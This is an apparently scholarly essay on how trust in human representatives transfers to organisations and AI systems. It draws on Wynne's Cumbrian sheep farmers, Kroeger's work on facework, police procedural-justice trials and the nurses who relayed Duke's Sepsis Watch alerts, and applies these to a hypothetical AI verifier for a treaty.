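Giddens described access points as places where abstract systems are vulnerable, and his examples of failure are mostly domestic. A woman whose heating engineers keep failing to repair her boiler learns to do it herself. An investor who loses money on a stockbroker's advice moves the rest into an ordinary account, or decides to hold only gold. Opting out becomes harder as the system gets larger, and the investor could stop using money altogether only by living in self-sufficient poverty. Giddens thought bad experiences may also lead people into "a sort of resigned cynicism".

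Giddens thought most people settle for a "bargain with modernity" that combines deference with scepticism. Someone who dislikes fluoride in the water may buy bottled water or even move to another district, but is unlikely to give up piped water. Giddens traced the deference partly to school, where science lessons begin with principles that seem beyond doubt and only advanced students learn how much scientists dispute. The scepticism appears in popular characters such as the mad scientist.

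On this account, people rarely stop depending on a system after one bad meeting, so the meeting's effects may be hard to see from outside. A case from the north of England shows how much people can hide while they continue to cooperate.

### Sheep farmers after Chernobyl

One of the epigraphs to Giddens's book is a passage by the writer James Bellini about the Chernobyl nuclear power station. In March 1986 the magazine *Soviet Life* ran a nine-page article on the plant headed "Total Safety", and the reactor accident followed in April. The radioactive cloud reached Britain, where government scientists advised hill farmers in Cumbria about the fallout. The sociologist Brian Wynne and his colleagues interviewed the farmers at length, and his *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992) reports what happened.

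Thunderstorms in May 1986 washed radioactive caesium onto the hills. Scientists and political leaders at once dismissed the effects as negligible. On 20 June the government suddenly banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas, with the assurance that this would last about three weeks. The farmers could cope with that, because few hill lambs are ready for sale before late August. After three weeks, the government extended the ban indefinitely, though over a smaller area. At one point it covered more than 4,000 British farms. In Cumbria the number fell from about 500 to 150 within three months, and those farms were still under restriction when Wynne published.

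The scientists had relied on how caesium behaves in alkaline clay, where it binds to the soil and plants cannot take it up, so a lamb would eat contaminated grass only once. But the Cumbrian hills are acid peat, in which caesium stays mobile, returns to the grass through the roots and gets into the lambs again. The scientists discovered this over the next two years, as caesium levels stayed high.

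Meanwhile their advice cost the farmers money. The government let farmers sell contaminated lambs if they marked them, but the price of marked lambs collapsed. Scientists told farmers to wait, because the levels would soon fall. The levels did not fall, and the farmers who waited missed the period for claiming compensation. Other advice showed that the advisers did not understand hill farming. They recommended keeping lambs longer on the cleaner grass in the valleys, but there is so little of it that one farmer said the valleys would be a desert in days. One official mentioned straw as feed, and a farmer said he had never heard of a sheep that would look at it.

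In one experiment, scientists spread the mineral bentonite on hillside plots to see whether it would bind the caesium, and fenced sheep in there. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming open hills would lose condition behind fences and ruin the trial. The scientists ignored them, but later quietly abandoned the experiment for the reason the farmers had given.

The farmers also saw the backstage, because the scientists were working in their fields. They watched the scientists decide where to take samples and saw the readings change over short distances. One farmer described a day when 13 or 14 sheep failed the radiation test, and a second test reduced the number to three. As Giddens would have predicted, seeing chance and improvisation weakened the farmers' belief in official statements. But Wynne also blames the frontstage. The uncertainty was damaging because it contradicted the certainty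 that scientists expressed in public. The farmers dealt with uncertainty all the time and had not expected certainty. One thought the scientists should have kept quiet and waited. A representative of the farmers' union remarked, "When a scientist says he doesn't know, perhaps there's hope for the future!"

Wynne's farmers resented that the scientists had been wrong and had not admitted a serious mistake. The scientists would have lost some face, in Goffman's sense, by admitting it. Because they kept silent, the farmers stopped believing them on a different question, whether the caesium had come from Chernobyl at all.

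The farms that stayed under restriction lay close to Sellafield, a nuclear complex where a reactor had caught fire in 1957. Scientists said they could rule Sellafield out because two forms of caesium decay at different speeds, so the ratio between them shows how old the material is. Fresh fallout from Chernobyl had a ratio of about two to one, whereas Sellafield's would be nearer ten to one. Many farmers did not believe this. When interviewers asked why, they talked about the secrecy after the 1957 fire, and the interviewers at first thought they had not answered the question. Scientists later admitted that only about half of the caesium came from Chernobyl and that the rest came from other sources, including weapons tests and the 1957 fire. The farmers were right to doubt the scientists' original explanation, although some of their reasons were poor, such as the idea that steam from the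 cooling towers had carried the contamination to the hills.

It is a single case, and the farmers were looking back on events that had already cost them money, so it can't show how much they had trusted the scientists before 1986. Unlike Giddens's passenger, who had no knowledge of her own to set against the steward's calm, they knew sheep, grass and hills better than the visitors did. Of the audiences for an AI verifier, the managers of Brenia's vaccine plant would be most like the farmers. If the commission's representative showed that she did not know how vaccine makers order fermentation tanks, the managers would probably doubt everything else she told them.

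### Trust or dependence

The farmers mostly kept their doubts about Sellafield to themselves and refused to admit them to journalists. They had relatives and neighbours who worked at the plant and depended on the official experts to declare their sheep fit for sale. "You can't argue with them because you don't know," one said. An outside observer who saw the farmers cooperating with the scientists might have concluded that they trusted them.

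Wynne (2004), in *¿Pueden las ovejas pastar seguras?*, the Spanish translation of an essay from the mid-1990s, argued that Giddens had mistaken the public's lack of open dissent for trust. In his view, people may know that they depend on experts and privately doubt them, yet act as if they trusted them because nothing else is practical. Wynne called this "virtual" or "conditional" trust. He cited a 1989 study by Jupp of people who lived near hazardous chemical plants in Britain. Most said they would go to the company first for information, yet they ranked it the least trusted of the possible sources and considered it trustworthy only as long as someone watched it closely. A researcher who had asked only where residents would go for information could easily have concluded that they trusted the company.

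Some of this criticism overlooks the 1990 book, where Giddens wrote that trust in abstract systems is often "a tacit acceptance of circumstances in which other alternatives are largely foreclosed", and that ambivalence lies at the core of all trust. His resigned cynic keeps using a system without believing in it. But he still counted much of this acceptance as trust and insisted that it was more than passive dependence. This makes his claim about access points hard to test where people cannot leave the system. The Cumbrian farmers brought their sheep for testing whether or not they believed the scientists, so their compliance is not evidence of whether the meetings had gone well.

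Giddens also said much more about what representatives display than about what they might learn. He described how ordinary people pick up expert knowledge and use it in their own lives. In Cumbria, though, the farmers had knowledge that could have saved the scientists a failed experiment, and the scientists did not take it in. A commission that took this seriously would want representatives who could take Brenia's explanation about the livestock disease back to the engineers and return with an answer.

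Wynne's distinction suggests looking for trust in what people say in private, or in what they do when an alternative appears. If a small member state with no satellites or laboratories accepted every finding for ten years, that would be weak evidence that it believed them. We would learn more from whether the state kept accepting them after a neighbour offered to share its intelligence.

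## How trust in a representative becomes trust in the system

Giddens thought that a calm steward reassures passengers about the engines, but he hardly explained how trust in one person becomes trust in a system. A passenger could instead conclude only that the steward is calm. Kroeger observed that almost every study of trust in organisations cites Giddens's passage on facework, but very few analyse it. The commission that runs Aldova and Brenia's AI verifier would need to know how trust carries over from a representative to the system, because people might like its spokeswoman and still not believe the verdicts she presents.

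### Trust in a role

In 2012 Kroeger described facework as "individual conduct which can make the organization appear trusting and/or trustworthy". In *FACEWORK* (2017), Kroeger reviewed how other writers had used the word, found much confusion between Giddens's idea and Goffman's, and proposed a formal definition to distinguish them.

The 2012 article also defines trust in an organisation. People who trust an organisation make themselves vulnerable to the actions of those it guides, because of what they know about its usual behaviour and the norms and incentives it sets. Aldova's prime minister trusts the commission in this sense if she leaves the vaccines in storage because she knows that it publishes its test results and dismisses anyone who alters a record.

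Kroeger links trust in the person to trust in the organisation through role-based trust, which is trust in someone as the holder of a position. For example, two Aldovan legislators might both believe the commission's spokeswoman. The first has known her for years and thinks she would never lie. The second has never met her, but thinks the commission would not let anyone present a figure without checking it. If she moved to another employer, the first legislator would still believe her, but the second would have no particular reason to, because that legislator's belief depended on an opinion of the commission.

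Kroeger argues that trust in a representative becomes trust in the organisation only if observers see the representative's conduct as typical of the organisation and directed by its roles and routines. Suppose a legislator asks about false alarms, and the commission's spokeswoman answers at once that the verifier misjudged ten of 200 planted cases. Her answer gives him reason to expect the same candour from staff he will never meet if he thinks the commission requires its presenters to volunteer the error rate, but not if he thinks she is just an honest person.

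Even when trust in a representative does transfer, it may extend to the commission but not to the verifier. Kroeger wrote about people whose conduct an organisation guides through rules, training and example. The spokeswoman's candour may be typical of colleagues who work under the same rules, but it cannot be typical of the software, which does not follow them. The legislator could reasonably conclude that the commission would tell him if it knew the verifier was failing, but her conduct helps him much less in judging whether the commission would know.

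### What the commission prescribes and what its spokeswoman adds

Kroeger borrows terms from figure skating to describe how the organisation sets the "compulsory figures" and the individual adds a "free skate". The commission can require its spokeswoman to state the error rate and list the records behind a finding, but it cannot write her reply to a legislator who asks whether she would leave her own children unvaccinated.

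Kroeger thinks representatives need the improvised part, and cites Luhmann's view that merely fulfilling a role does little to win trust. People want some sign of the individual's own commitment. The publishing executives Kroeger interviewed mentioned learning a business partner's "style" and doing more for the partner than they had to. They also valued payment in advance, which commits money. The commission could make a similar gesture by showing Brenia its evidence a week before publication, although this would give Brenia a week to remove other evidence if it were guilty.

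Outsiders often cannot tell the prescribed parts of a representative's performance from the improvised ones. This helps an organisation with a gifted representative, because observers may credit it with abilities that are hers alone. Kroeger regards this as the clearest case of trust in a person "rubbing off" on an organisation. But legislators who credited the commission with its spokeswoman's openness might discover, when she fell ill, that her deputy had never heard of the error rate.

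A mistaken belief of this kind can become true later, because on Kroeger's account what representatives improvise may become part of the organisation's routines. If the spokeswoman liked to open her briefings with the best objection to the finding, and delegates came to value this, the commission could make it a rule and the deputy would have to learn it.

### Passing trust on to the next representative

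Trust in an organisation can also lead to trust in its representative. Someone who already trusts the commission takes less risk in relying on a new spokesman, so the two need not start with the small exchanges of confidences through which strangers build personal trust. Kroeger compares this existing trust to a stepping stone. It makes the relationship easier to start, but later meetings can still raise or lower the person's opinion of the spokesman, and then of the organisation.

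Kroeger's best example comes from a production director at a British publishing house. She told him that her firm's close relationship with its main printers had begun soon after the Second World War and had grown for 60 or 70 years, longer than anyone had worked at either company. Three other interviewees agreed. Newcomers learn how to behave in such a relationship from colleagues, sometimes by accompanying the person they will replace. One interviewee thought the firm had kept its culture of trust because it kept recruiting a particular kind of person.

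The evidence is thin. Kroeger held 21 long interviews with senior executives at large publishers and some of their partners to establish that his ideas were basically sound. People in a partnership that has lasted 70 years can describe how they think it survived, but they cannot say how many similar partnerships collapsed or whether good prices mattered more than trust. A publisher also finds out within weeks whether its printers have done their job, so inherited trust cannot differ much from what the printers' work justifies. Aldova's officials, however, might inherit their trust in the commission from predecessors who never learned whether it had been right.

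### How the transfer fails

People sometimes attribute a representative's conduct to personality. Kroeger found that editors' success often rested on close relationships with one or more bestselling authors, and that when a competitor poached an editor, it was not uncommon for those authors to follow. They had trusted the editor, not the firm. Editors had a reason to keep that trust personal, because their hold on famous authors gave them power over their employers.

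A representative who seems untypical of the organisation earns no trust for it, and Kroeger adds that one who visibly distances themselves from it may create distrust. If the spokeswoman told an Aldovan minister that her colleagues had wanted to hide the error rate and she had refused, he would think better of her and worse of the commission. The director would then find it hard to dismiss her. If she resigned over a disputed verdict, Aldova might not believe her successor.

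Kroeger points out that an inadequate representative, on the other hand, is likely to erode trust in an organisation even when observers regard him as an exception, because they may doubt an organisation that cannot find suitable people for important jobs. If the commission's envoy to the vaccine plant does not know what a fermentation tank is for, the managers may decide that the commission's staff are ignorant, or that this man is unusually ignorant and the commission sent him anyway. Either conclusion would lower their opinion of the commission. A knowledgeable envoy improves their opinion only if they think his colleagues are like him. Kroeger made no claim about the size of these effects, but his account gives a reason to expect that bad encounters reduce trust in an organisation more than good ones increase it.

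Divided loyalty causes a different kind of failure. Organisation researchers use the term boundary spanners for people who represent an organisation to outsiders. Outside partners want evidence that a boundary spanner has some independence and cares about their interests too. Her colleagues know how easily she could abuse that independence, and want proof that she is on their side. Kroeger notes that she cannot easily present herself differently to each group, because both often judge her by the same decisions. If her superiors respond by restricting her, she loses the freedom that made her convincing to partners, and probably some of the goodwill that motivated her.

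This problem would be worse on a commission that two rivals run jointly than it is in publishing. If the spokeswoman is Aldovan and announces an 85 per cent probability of a breach, Brenian newspapers will point out her nationality. If she concedes that the livestock disease could explain the extra tanks, some Aldovans will question her loyalty. Kroeger thinks there is no "off-the-shelf" solution even for ordinary firms.

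### Good and bad encounters with the police

Interviews cannot show how large these effects are. To measure them, researchers have to ask people separately about the representative they met and about the organisation. Criminologists have done much of this work, because police officers meet the public constantly and hardly anyone can choose a different police force.

The American political scientist Wesley Skogan made the best-known claim in 2006, using surveys from several American cities, England and Wales, and St Petersburg in Russia. People who had recently had a bad encounter with the police were much less confident in them than people who had had no encounter, while those who had had a good one were only slightly more confident. In Chicago, he estimated that a bad experience had four to fourteen times the effect of a good one. His message for the police was, "You can't win, you can just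 cut your losses." According to the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research, Skogan surveyed 1,450 Chicagoans in 2015, of whom nearly 30 per cent said the police had stopped them in the past year, and concluded that a stop-and-search policy can lower public trust.

These surveys asked people for their opinions only once, after any encounter with the police. People who already disliked the police may have remembered an ordinary stop as a bad one, so some of the low confidence blamed on stops may have existed before them. Officers also stop some groups more than others, and those groups may have other reasons for low confidence.

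The pattern also depends on the opinion being measured. *Contact and confidence* tested Skogan's finding on a survey of Londoners conducted in 2005 and 2006. Unsatisfactory contacts were associated with worse opinions of the police on every measure. Satisfactory contacts were associated with somewhat better opinions of officers' fairness and engagement with the community, but their association with opinions of police effectiveness was much weaker.

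Researchers in Australia got closer to measuring change by questioning the same adults in 2007 and again in 2009. About 440 of the 1,190 who answered the second survey had dealt with the police in the previous year. People who thought the officers had treated them very fairly came to regard the police as fairer, and this gain was at least as large as the loss among people who felt badly treated. Bad treatment also lowered people's opinion of how well the police fought crime, but good treatment did not raise it. The well-treated group had only about 40 people, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

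The difference between fairness and effectiveness could matter a great deal to an AI verifier. A spokeswoman who listened carefully to Brenia's account of the livestock disease might persuade its officials that the commission was treating them fairly. But Aldova mainly wants to know whether the verifier catches cheats. If governments are at all like the people in these surveys, her manner would do little to convince Aldova that it does, but a bungled briefing might make Aldova doubt the verifier.

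Experiments can rule out the influence of earlier opinions by randomly assigning people to good or bad encounters. *Evaluating the relative impact of positive and negative encounters with police* (2016) describes such an experiment, which used videos of traffic stops. Fair treatment affected viewers less than unfair treatment did, but there was little support for the idea that only bad encounters matter. Watching an officer be rude to someone else is a milder experience than being stopped.

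### Two trials at the roadside

Police in Queensland set up roadside checkpoints and breath-test drivers at random. An ordinary test lasts 20 or 30 seconds, in which the officer tells the driver how to blow into the device and lets them go if the result is clear. Mazerolle, Bennett and colleagues (2012), in *Procedural justice, routine encounters and citizen perceptions of police*, randomly assigned 60 of these operations to either this routine or a script. Officers with the script greeted the driver, explained the purpose of the tests and invited questions. They also talked about road deaths, thanked the driver for something such as wearing a seatbelt, and handed over a newsletter.

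The researchers based the script on "procedural justice", the theory that people accept an authority more readily if it treats them with respect, lets them speak, decides neutrally and shows that it means well. More than 20,000 drivers went through the two kinds of checkpoint and received a questionnaire to post back.

The drivers who had heard the script were more satisfied with the police, but the difference was small, at 0.18 standard deviations. A randomly chosen driver who had heard the script would be more satisfied than a randomly chosen driver who had not about 55 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. The script had an even smaller effect, 0.07 standard deviations, on how willingly drivers said they had complied. Drivers who had heard it were also 1.24 times as likely to report that their views on drink-driving had changed.

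These results concern the encounter itself. In another paper on the trial, *Shaping Citizen Perceptions of Police Legitimacy*, Mazerolle, Antrobus and colleagues (2013) examined whether the stop also changed drivers' views of the police in general, the transfer that Kroeger describes. They concluded that it did, largely by changing drivers' views of the encounter. In a University of Queensland announcement, project manager Sarah Bennett described a "dramatic effect" on how people saw the police as a whole, but "dramatic" is a strong word for a trial whose published effect on satisfaction was 0.18.

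The trial has other weaknesses. Few drivers returned the questionnaire, and those who did may not have been typical, although the response rate was about the same in both groups. The scripted stops lasted about a minute and a half, roughly four times as long as usual. Bennett thought the quality of the conversation mattered, not its length, but the trial's design could not separate the two. The script also took a lot of time and effort to deliver. In the pilot, 300 scripted conversations took up a whole four-hour operation and exhausted the officers.

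MacQueen and Bradford (2015) then tried to repeat the result in Scotland, in *Enhancing public trust and police legitimacy during road traffic encounters*. They worked with all 20 of the country's road policing units during the Christmas safety campaign of 2013–14, matching the units in pairs and randomly choosing which would change their practice. Police in Scotland may not breath-test drivers at random, so the stops were more varied than in Queensland and often included a check of lights and tyres. Officers disliked the idea of a script, so the researchers gave them a list of key messages to work into the conversation in their own words, a reminder card, and a leaflet for the driver.

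Scottish drivers' trust in the officers who had stopped them, and their satisfaction with those officers, fell in the units that used the messages, compared with the units that did not. The researchers found no significant effect on trust in the police in general or on whether drivers saw the police as legitimate. Drivers may have attributed the conduct to the individual officers, or the effect on general opinions may have been too small to detect with only 20 units.

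One explanation for the difference between the trials is that Scottish officers had less room to improve. Many already explained the reason for a stop, reassured the driver and tried to build rapport. MacQueen and Bradford foresaw that the messages might therefore add little. But this would better explain trust staying the same than falling.

Their presentation *The Scottish Community Engagement Trial* lists communication failures, police culture, and how fairly the force treats its own officers among the possible causes. Scotland had merged eight regional forces into one only months before. Kroeger had argued that representatives who feel mistrusted by their own organisation lose the will to do more than their role requires, and cannot be forced to. The Scottish result is consistent with this argument but does not prove it. It is also a warning to a commission that wants to improve its spokespeople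 by giving them approved phrases. Queensland's officers followed a much stricter script with better results, but their script replaced an almost wordless encounter.

In a third trial, uniformed officers in New Haven, Connecticut, made friendly visits to randomly chosen homes without enforcing anything. According to *A field experiment on community policing and police legitimacy* (2019), a single visit improved residents' attitudes to the police, and the improvement was still measurable three weeks later. This is better evidence than any survey could provide that good encounters can earn trust. But the visits placed no burden on the residents, and three weeks is short compared with how long a treaty must last.

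### Clinics in Sierra Leone

Opinions on a questionnaire may not predict what people do when relying on a system is dangerous. *Building Resilient Health Systems* (Darin Christensen, Oeindrila Dube and colleagues, 2021) reports what people did in such a situation, which the researchers were able to observe by chance. About two years before the Ebola epidemic of 2014–15 reached Sierra Leone, they had randomly assigned some government clinics to one of two schemes and left others as they were. In the first scheme, local people met the clinic's staff to discuss the quality of care and agree on improvements. In the second, clinic staff could win awards for good performance.

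Over the next year, both schemes increased clinic use and patient satisfaction, and children's health improved substantially around the clinics that held the meetings. During the epidemic, areas with either scheme reported more Ebola cases but had fewer deaths from the disease. The researchers favor the explanation that sick people there were more willing to come forward because they had come to expect better care.

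Patients with Ebola symptoms could hide at home, so their decision to come to the clinic is better evidence of trust than the compliance of the Cumbrian sheep farmers, who needed the scientists' approval to sell their animals. However, the schemes seem to have changed the care as well as the meetings between staff and patients. Parents whose children were healthier had good reason to go back even if the nurses were no friendlier, so the experiment cannot show what the meetings alone achieved. For Aldova and Brenia's commission, the closest equivalent would be to let Brenian scientists point out mistakes in the verifier, correct those mistakes, and show the scientists the result. Sending a more charming spokeswoman would be a much weaker measure.

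### From citizens to governments

A government that suspects a rival of making anthrax is in a different position from a driver at a checkpoint. One reason comes from the theory behind the roadside trials. MacQueen and Bradford explain that people are especially alert to fair treatment from those who have power over them and represent a group they feel they belong to. When a police officer treats a driver with respect, the driver learns that his own community values him. Brenia's ministers do not belong to Aldova's community and may not care whether an Aldovan inspector respects them. The effect is more plausible among the scientists on the commission, who share a profession.

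The drivers also had little to lose, since most presumably passed the breath test and drove on. The trials are therefore weak evidence of how courtesy affects people who receive bad news, and every meeting about the vaccine plant would concern an accusation. In the Australian surveys, people unhappy with the outcome of an encounter lost more confidence in police effectiveness than those unhappy with how officers had treated them. Brenia would be unhappy with the outcome however well the spokeswoman behaved. If it was guilty, it would also have a motive to provoke her into a mistake and publicise it.

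Governments employ people whose job is to resist charm. Aldova's intelligence service would expect Brenia to send likeable scientists, and might run extra checks if one were unusually likeable. Skilful facework could therefore count against a representative, whereas politeness is unlikely to count against a policeman.

A government does not automatically share its delegate's trust. An Aldovan delegate might come to trust the spokeswoman completely and change nothing, because his instructions come from ministry officials who have never met her. Kroeger argues that an organisation can be said to trust when its members share habits of trusting that newcomers learn and continue. The delegate's trust would matter more if the ministry adopted a routine, such as asking the commission for an explanation before making any public accusation. Other officials could oppose such a routine. Kroeger describes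 publishing managers who tried to make their departments rely less on personal relationships and more on a formal approach to building trust, and he sees this as a struggle over who controls trust. In Aldova, the army and the foreign ministry might have the same struggle over the commission.

Unlike the drivers, Kroeger's publishers resemble rival states in that they deal with each other repeatedly, have partly opposed interests and act through representatives. But they want to do business together and can find another printer. The police studies at least involve an organisation that people cannot easily leave.

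Of the measured results, the damage from bad encounters seems most likely to apply to governments too, since a hostile government has even more reason than a citizen to remember a mistake. This is a guess, because none of these researchers studied governments. A larger treaty's commission could test it by rotating its presenters among member states at random and confidentially asking delegates what they thought of the presenter, the commission and the verifier. With a few dozen delegations, it could probably detect only large effects, and some delegates would answer as their governments told them to.

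## Human representatives of AI systems in hospitals and government

Police officers and publishers represent organisations made up of people, but in November 2018 a group of nurses at Duke University Hospital in Durham, North Carolina, began to represent a computer model. The model, Sepsis Watch, estimated which emergency patients were about to develop sepsis, a reaction to infection and the leading cause of death in American hospitals. The nurses phoned its warnings to doctors who did not see its screen, and neither group could find out why it had picked a particular patient. A spokeswoman who presented an AI verifier's findings to Aldova's ministers would be in much the same position as the nurses.

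### Warnings by telephone

Doctors can treat sepsis if they recognise it early, but its symptoms resemble those of other illnesses, and specialists who review the same case often disagree about whether the patient has it. An earlier automatic warning at Duke popped up more than 100 times a day for some high-risk patients, and staff cancelled 86 per cent of the notifications, according to *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019). The researchers, who built Sepsis Watch, therefore wanted a person to screen its warnings and pass them on.

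The model, trained on 32 million data points from local patient records, gave every emergency patient a new risk score each hour. A tablet showed patients with scores above 60 per cent in red. A nurse from the hospital's rapid response team watched the tablet from another part of the building and called the senior emergency doctor about each red patient. The nurse had no authority to diagnose or treat. If the doctor agreed that the patient needed treatment for sepsis, the nurse checked that staff completed each recommended step.

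Only about one in five patients above the threshold had sepsis, so a score of 60 per cent did not mean a 60 per cent chance of sepsis. Aldova's legislators would naturally read the verifier's 85 per cent as a probability, and someone would have to find out whether it was.

Doctors could put up with so many false alarms because they only had to look at the patient again after a warning, which did not take long. They did not have to accept a diagnosis from the model. Aldova could likewise treat a finding about the vaccine plant as a reason to ask Brenia questions. But checking would take months, and Brenia would probably see even the questions as an accusation.

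### What made doctors listen

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish and the sociologist Elizabeth Anne Watkins studied the Duke project for two years. In *Repairing Innovation* (2020), they argue that a new AI system breaks working relationships, which somebody has to repair before the system is useful. At Duke, nurses did most of this repair work. Their calls reversed the usual chain of command, because they were now prompting senior doctors, many of whom they had never met. One nurse remembered thinking "Are you kidding me?", according to Hao's *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked* (2023).

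Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020) interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency doctors for *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*. The nurses had worked out their own methods, such as discussing several patients in one call, avoiding the change of shift, and asking whether it was a good time to talk. Many also read the patient's chart before calling, which the designers had not planned. One nurse would mention the patient's cough and the tests the doctor had already ordered, to show that she had done some work before interrupting. She would not have argued with a doctor who disagreed, because the doctor had seen the patient and she had not.

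A nurse who had read the chart gave the doctors her own clinical judgement along with the model's score, and she could answer questions about the patient but not about the model. The equivalent for the commission would be a spokeswoman who had examined the import records and satellite images herself.

The doctors had other reasons to cooperate. They found a phone call harder to ignore than a pop-up and less tiring than a stream of pop-ups, and they still made the final decision. Duke's own clinicians led the project, presented the model's successes and failures at staff meetings, and won the support of senior managers, who considered sepsis a priority. Elish told Hao that if you don't have an explainable algorithm, "you need to build trust in other ways."

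Although the nurses got the doctors' attention, they didn't win much trust for the model. One doctor complained that whenever he ordered blood cultures, a call followed an hour later, so the warning only reflected his own suspicion of an infection. Another had sent at least two patients to intensive care without receiving a warning about them. The nurses trusted the model more, partly because they had seen it get cases right and the project team gave them data on its results. Several doctors asked for similar feedback, especially about patients the model had caught and they had missed. Some said they did most of what the hospital needed even when they doubted a warning, by watching the patient more closely or ordering tests sooner.

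This favourable evidence comes from people close to the project. Sendak and colleagues were describing their own product, and four of the 15 people whom Sandhu and colleagues interviewed had helped to design it. Hospital managers said that care had improved dramatically, but Hao describes the evidence as anecdotal. According to Royer's (2020) summary of their report, Elish and Watkins wondered whether the calls had improved care simply by keeping sepsis in doctors' minds. If so, nurses' calls about randomly chosen patients might also have done some good. Duke has at least kept the system, since its innovation institute, DIHI (2025), listed the expansion of a second version to another Duke hospital.

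Nurses reviewed the warnings from a different sepsis model and passed on about 55 per cent. According to *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, patients whose warnings they passed on were more likely to receive antibiotics in time. The nurses may have been good at picking the warnings that mattered, but they may also have picked patients who looked so ill that doctors would have treated them promptly anyway.

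### What the work cost

In *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, the Duke nurse Dina Sarro recalls doctors asking why the model had flagged a patient. "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm," she says. The question was reasonable, but she was the only person they could ask, and she had to put up with their irritation and stay polite so that they would answer the next call. Elish and Watkins call this emotional labour and consider it hidden and undervalued. HealthExec's *Duke U thinks health AI through* relays their view that it takes a toll on nurses' well-being. However, many of the nurses Sandhu and colleagues interviewed were proud of the role and enjoyed the detective work.

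The arrangement may also have harmed patients. The model was useful because it could flag patients before they looked ill, but nurses felt uncomfortable calling a doctor with so little evidence and sometimes waited for more test results. A spokeswoman with a reputation to protect would have the same reason to wait. She might hold back an early finding about Brenia's plant until the satellite pictures made it easier to defend, and by then Brenia could have moved the tanks.

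### Experiments with and without a human

Sepsis Watch had no comparison group, so it cannot show what would have happened without the nurses. Experimenters have tested this by describing an AI system, with or without a human beside it, to randomly chosen groups of people. In government, the early results favoured involving a human. In 2021, Naomi Aoki of the University of Tokyo reported an online experiment whose title stressed the importance of assuring people that "humans are still in the decision loop" for public trust in AI. The review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a 2020 German experiment by Starke and Lünich in which citizens thought AI less legitimate than human decision-makers, but the gap narrowed when it supported officials instead of replacing them.

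Medical experiments seemed to contradict this. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) reports two preregistered studies with 2,280 participants. Everyone read the same medical advice, but each was told that it came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor together with an AI. Participants rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic if they believed an AI had been involved, even alongside a doctor.

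The two sets of results are compatible because people's expectations differ. Hearing that a human is involved relieves people who expect a machine to decide alone, but keeping the doctor does not make up for the disappointment of people who expect a doctor and hear that a machine is involved.

*Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients' Trust* (Chen and Cui, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 1,762 American adults in four groups. According to a summary in *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, trust in the doctor and willingness to seek the doctor's help were highest when the doctor was described as not using AI and lowest when described as using it extensively.

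The commission should ask what Aldova and Brenia would compare its verifier with. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, so the alternative to an AI with a spokeswoman might be an AI alone, or each government's own opinion of the other. An AI with a spokeswoman would compare well with either. But if a treaty already had respected human inspectors, telling states that the inspectors now relied heavily on an AI could reduce confidence in them, and having the same inspectors present the results might not restore it.

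### How much the human adds

Studies that offer people several kinds of assurance at once make it easier to judge how much a human representative helps. *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 3,000 American adults. Respondents were more likely to trust and choose medical AI if a clinician was present, if it performed better, if the national regulator had approved it, if a national or local body had certified it, or if its training data were representative. *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI* (Healthcare Purchasing News, 2026), which appears to cover the same survey, reports that a clinician's presence raised the likelihood of choosing an AI-assisted visit by 18.4 per cent, but that accuracy mattered more than any other factor.

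In a British experiment on government decisions, Laszlo Horvath and colleagues asked 2,143 people which systems they would prefer for processing visas and parking permits. Human involvement made people more willing to accept AI, but cost and accuracy mattered more, according to the University of Exeter's *Human input boosts citizens' acceptance of AI and perceptions of fairness*.

The surveys told respondents how accurate the system was. Aldova would not know the accuracy, because it would have only the score on planted cases. When people are unsure how accurate a system is, they may rely more on the human, as Giddens expected of frightened passengers. The surveys cannot confirm this because their respondents already knew the accuracy.

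Public demand for human control seems to be growing. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compares two waves of a survey. In the second wave, people wanted more human control in almost every scenario, including decisions about loans and insurance premiums. Yet the share who favoured collaboration between humans and AI fell from 72 to 67 per cent, mainly because fewer people chose an AI decision with human oversight. Some people probably no longer found human oversight reassuring enough and wanted a human to make the decision.

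People also say they want different things from the human. Participants in *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) tried an AI system that interviewed people and summarised their experiences for a group decision. They accepted it for collecting and combining views but not for making the final decision. Some feared that it would change their words and wanted to check its summaries against the transcripts. Brenia's scientists might likewise prefer reading the import records to discussing them.

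A human representative can more easily make an AI seem fair than capable. In *Capable but Amoral?*, Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues (2022) compared human and AI experts on ethical decisions and found that participants considered the humans more morally trustworthy but less capable. This fits the police surveys, in which courteous officers improved opinions of fairness more than opinions of effectiveness. A spokeswoman could probably persuade Brenia that somebody had considered its side, but she would do much less to persuade Aldova that the software could find anthrax.

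She might even arouse suspicion. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* describes an experiment on hiring discrimination with more than 11,000 people in eight European countries. Respondents who first thought about human recruiters discriminating became less worried about discrimination by AI, and those who first thought about AI became more critical of humans. If Brenia expects any Aldovan to be biased, it may prefer the software to an Aldovan representative.

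Facts about AI may change people's views more than contact with it does. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) describes an experiment in which Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv randomly assigned more than 1,500 workers to receive tasks from either a human manager or an algorithm. Weeks later, the experience had barely changed the workers' views on AI in government, whereas factual information about the technology changed people's opinions significantly. The workers had dealt with the algorithm itself and not with someone who represented it, but their reaction suggests that a demonstration of the verifier would achieve little unless someone explained what it showed.

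Almost all of these experiments concern a human who makes or supervises the decision, so they provide little evidence about someone who only presents it, as the commission's spokeswoman would. They also measure reactions to a description. Participants cannot know whether the human in it would catch any mistakes, so a powerless supervisor might reassure them as much as a vigilant one. Spatola (2026) warns in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that American policymakers are adopting human review as their default safeguard, on the politically reassuring assumption that it preserves accountability.

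### The moral crumple zone

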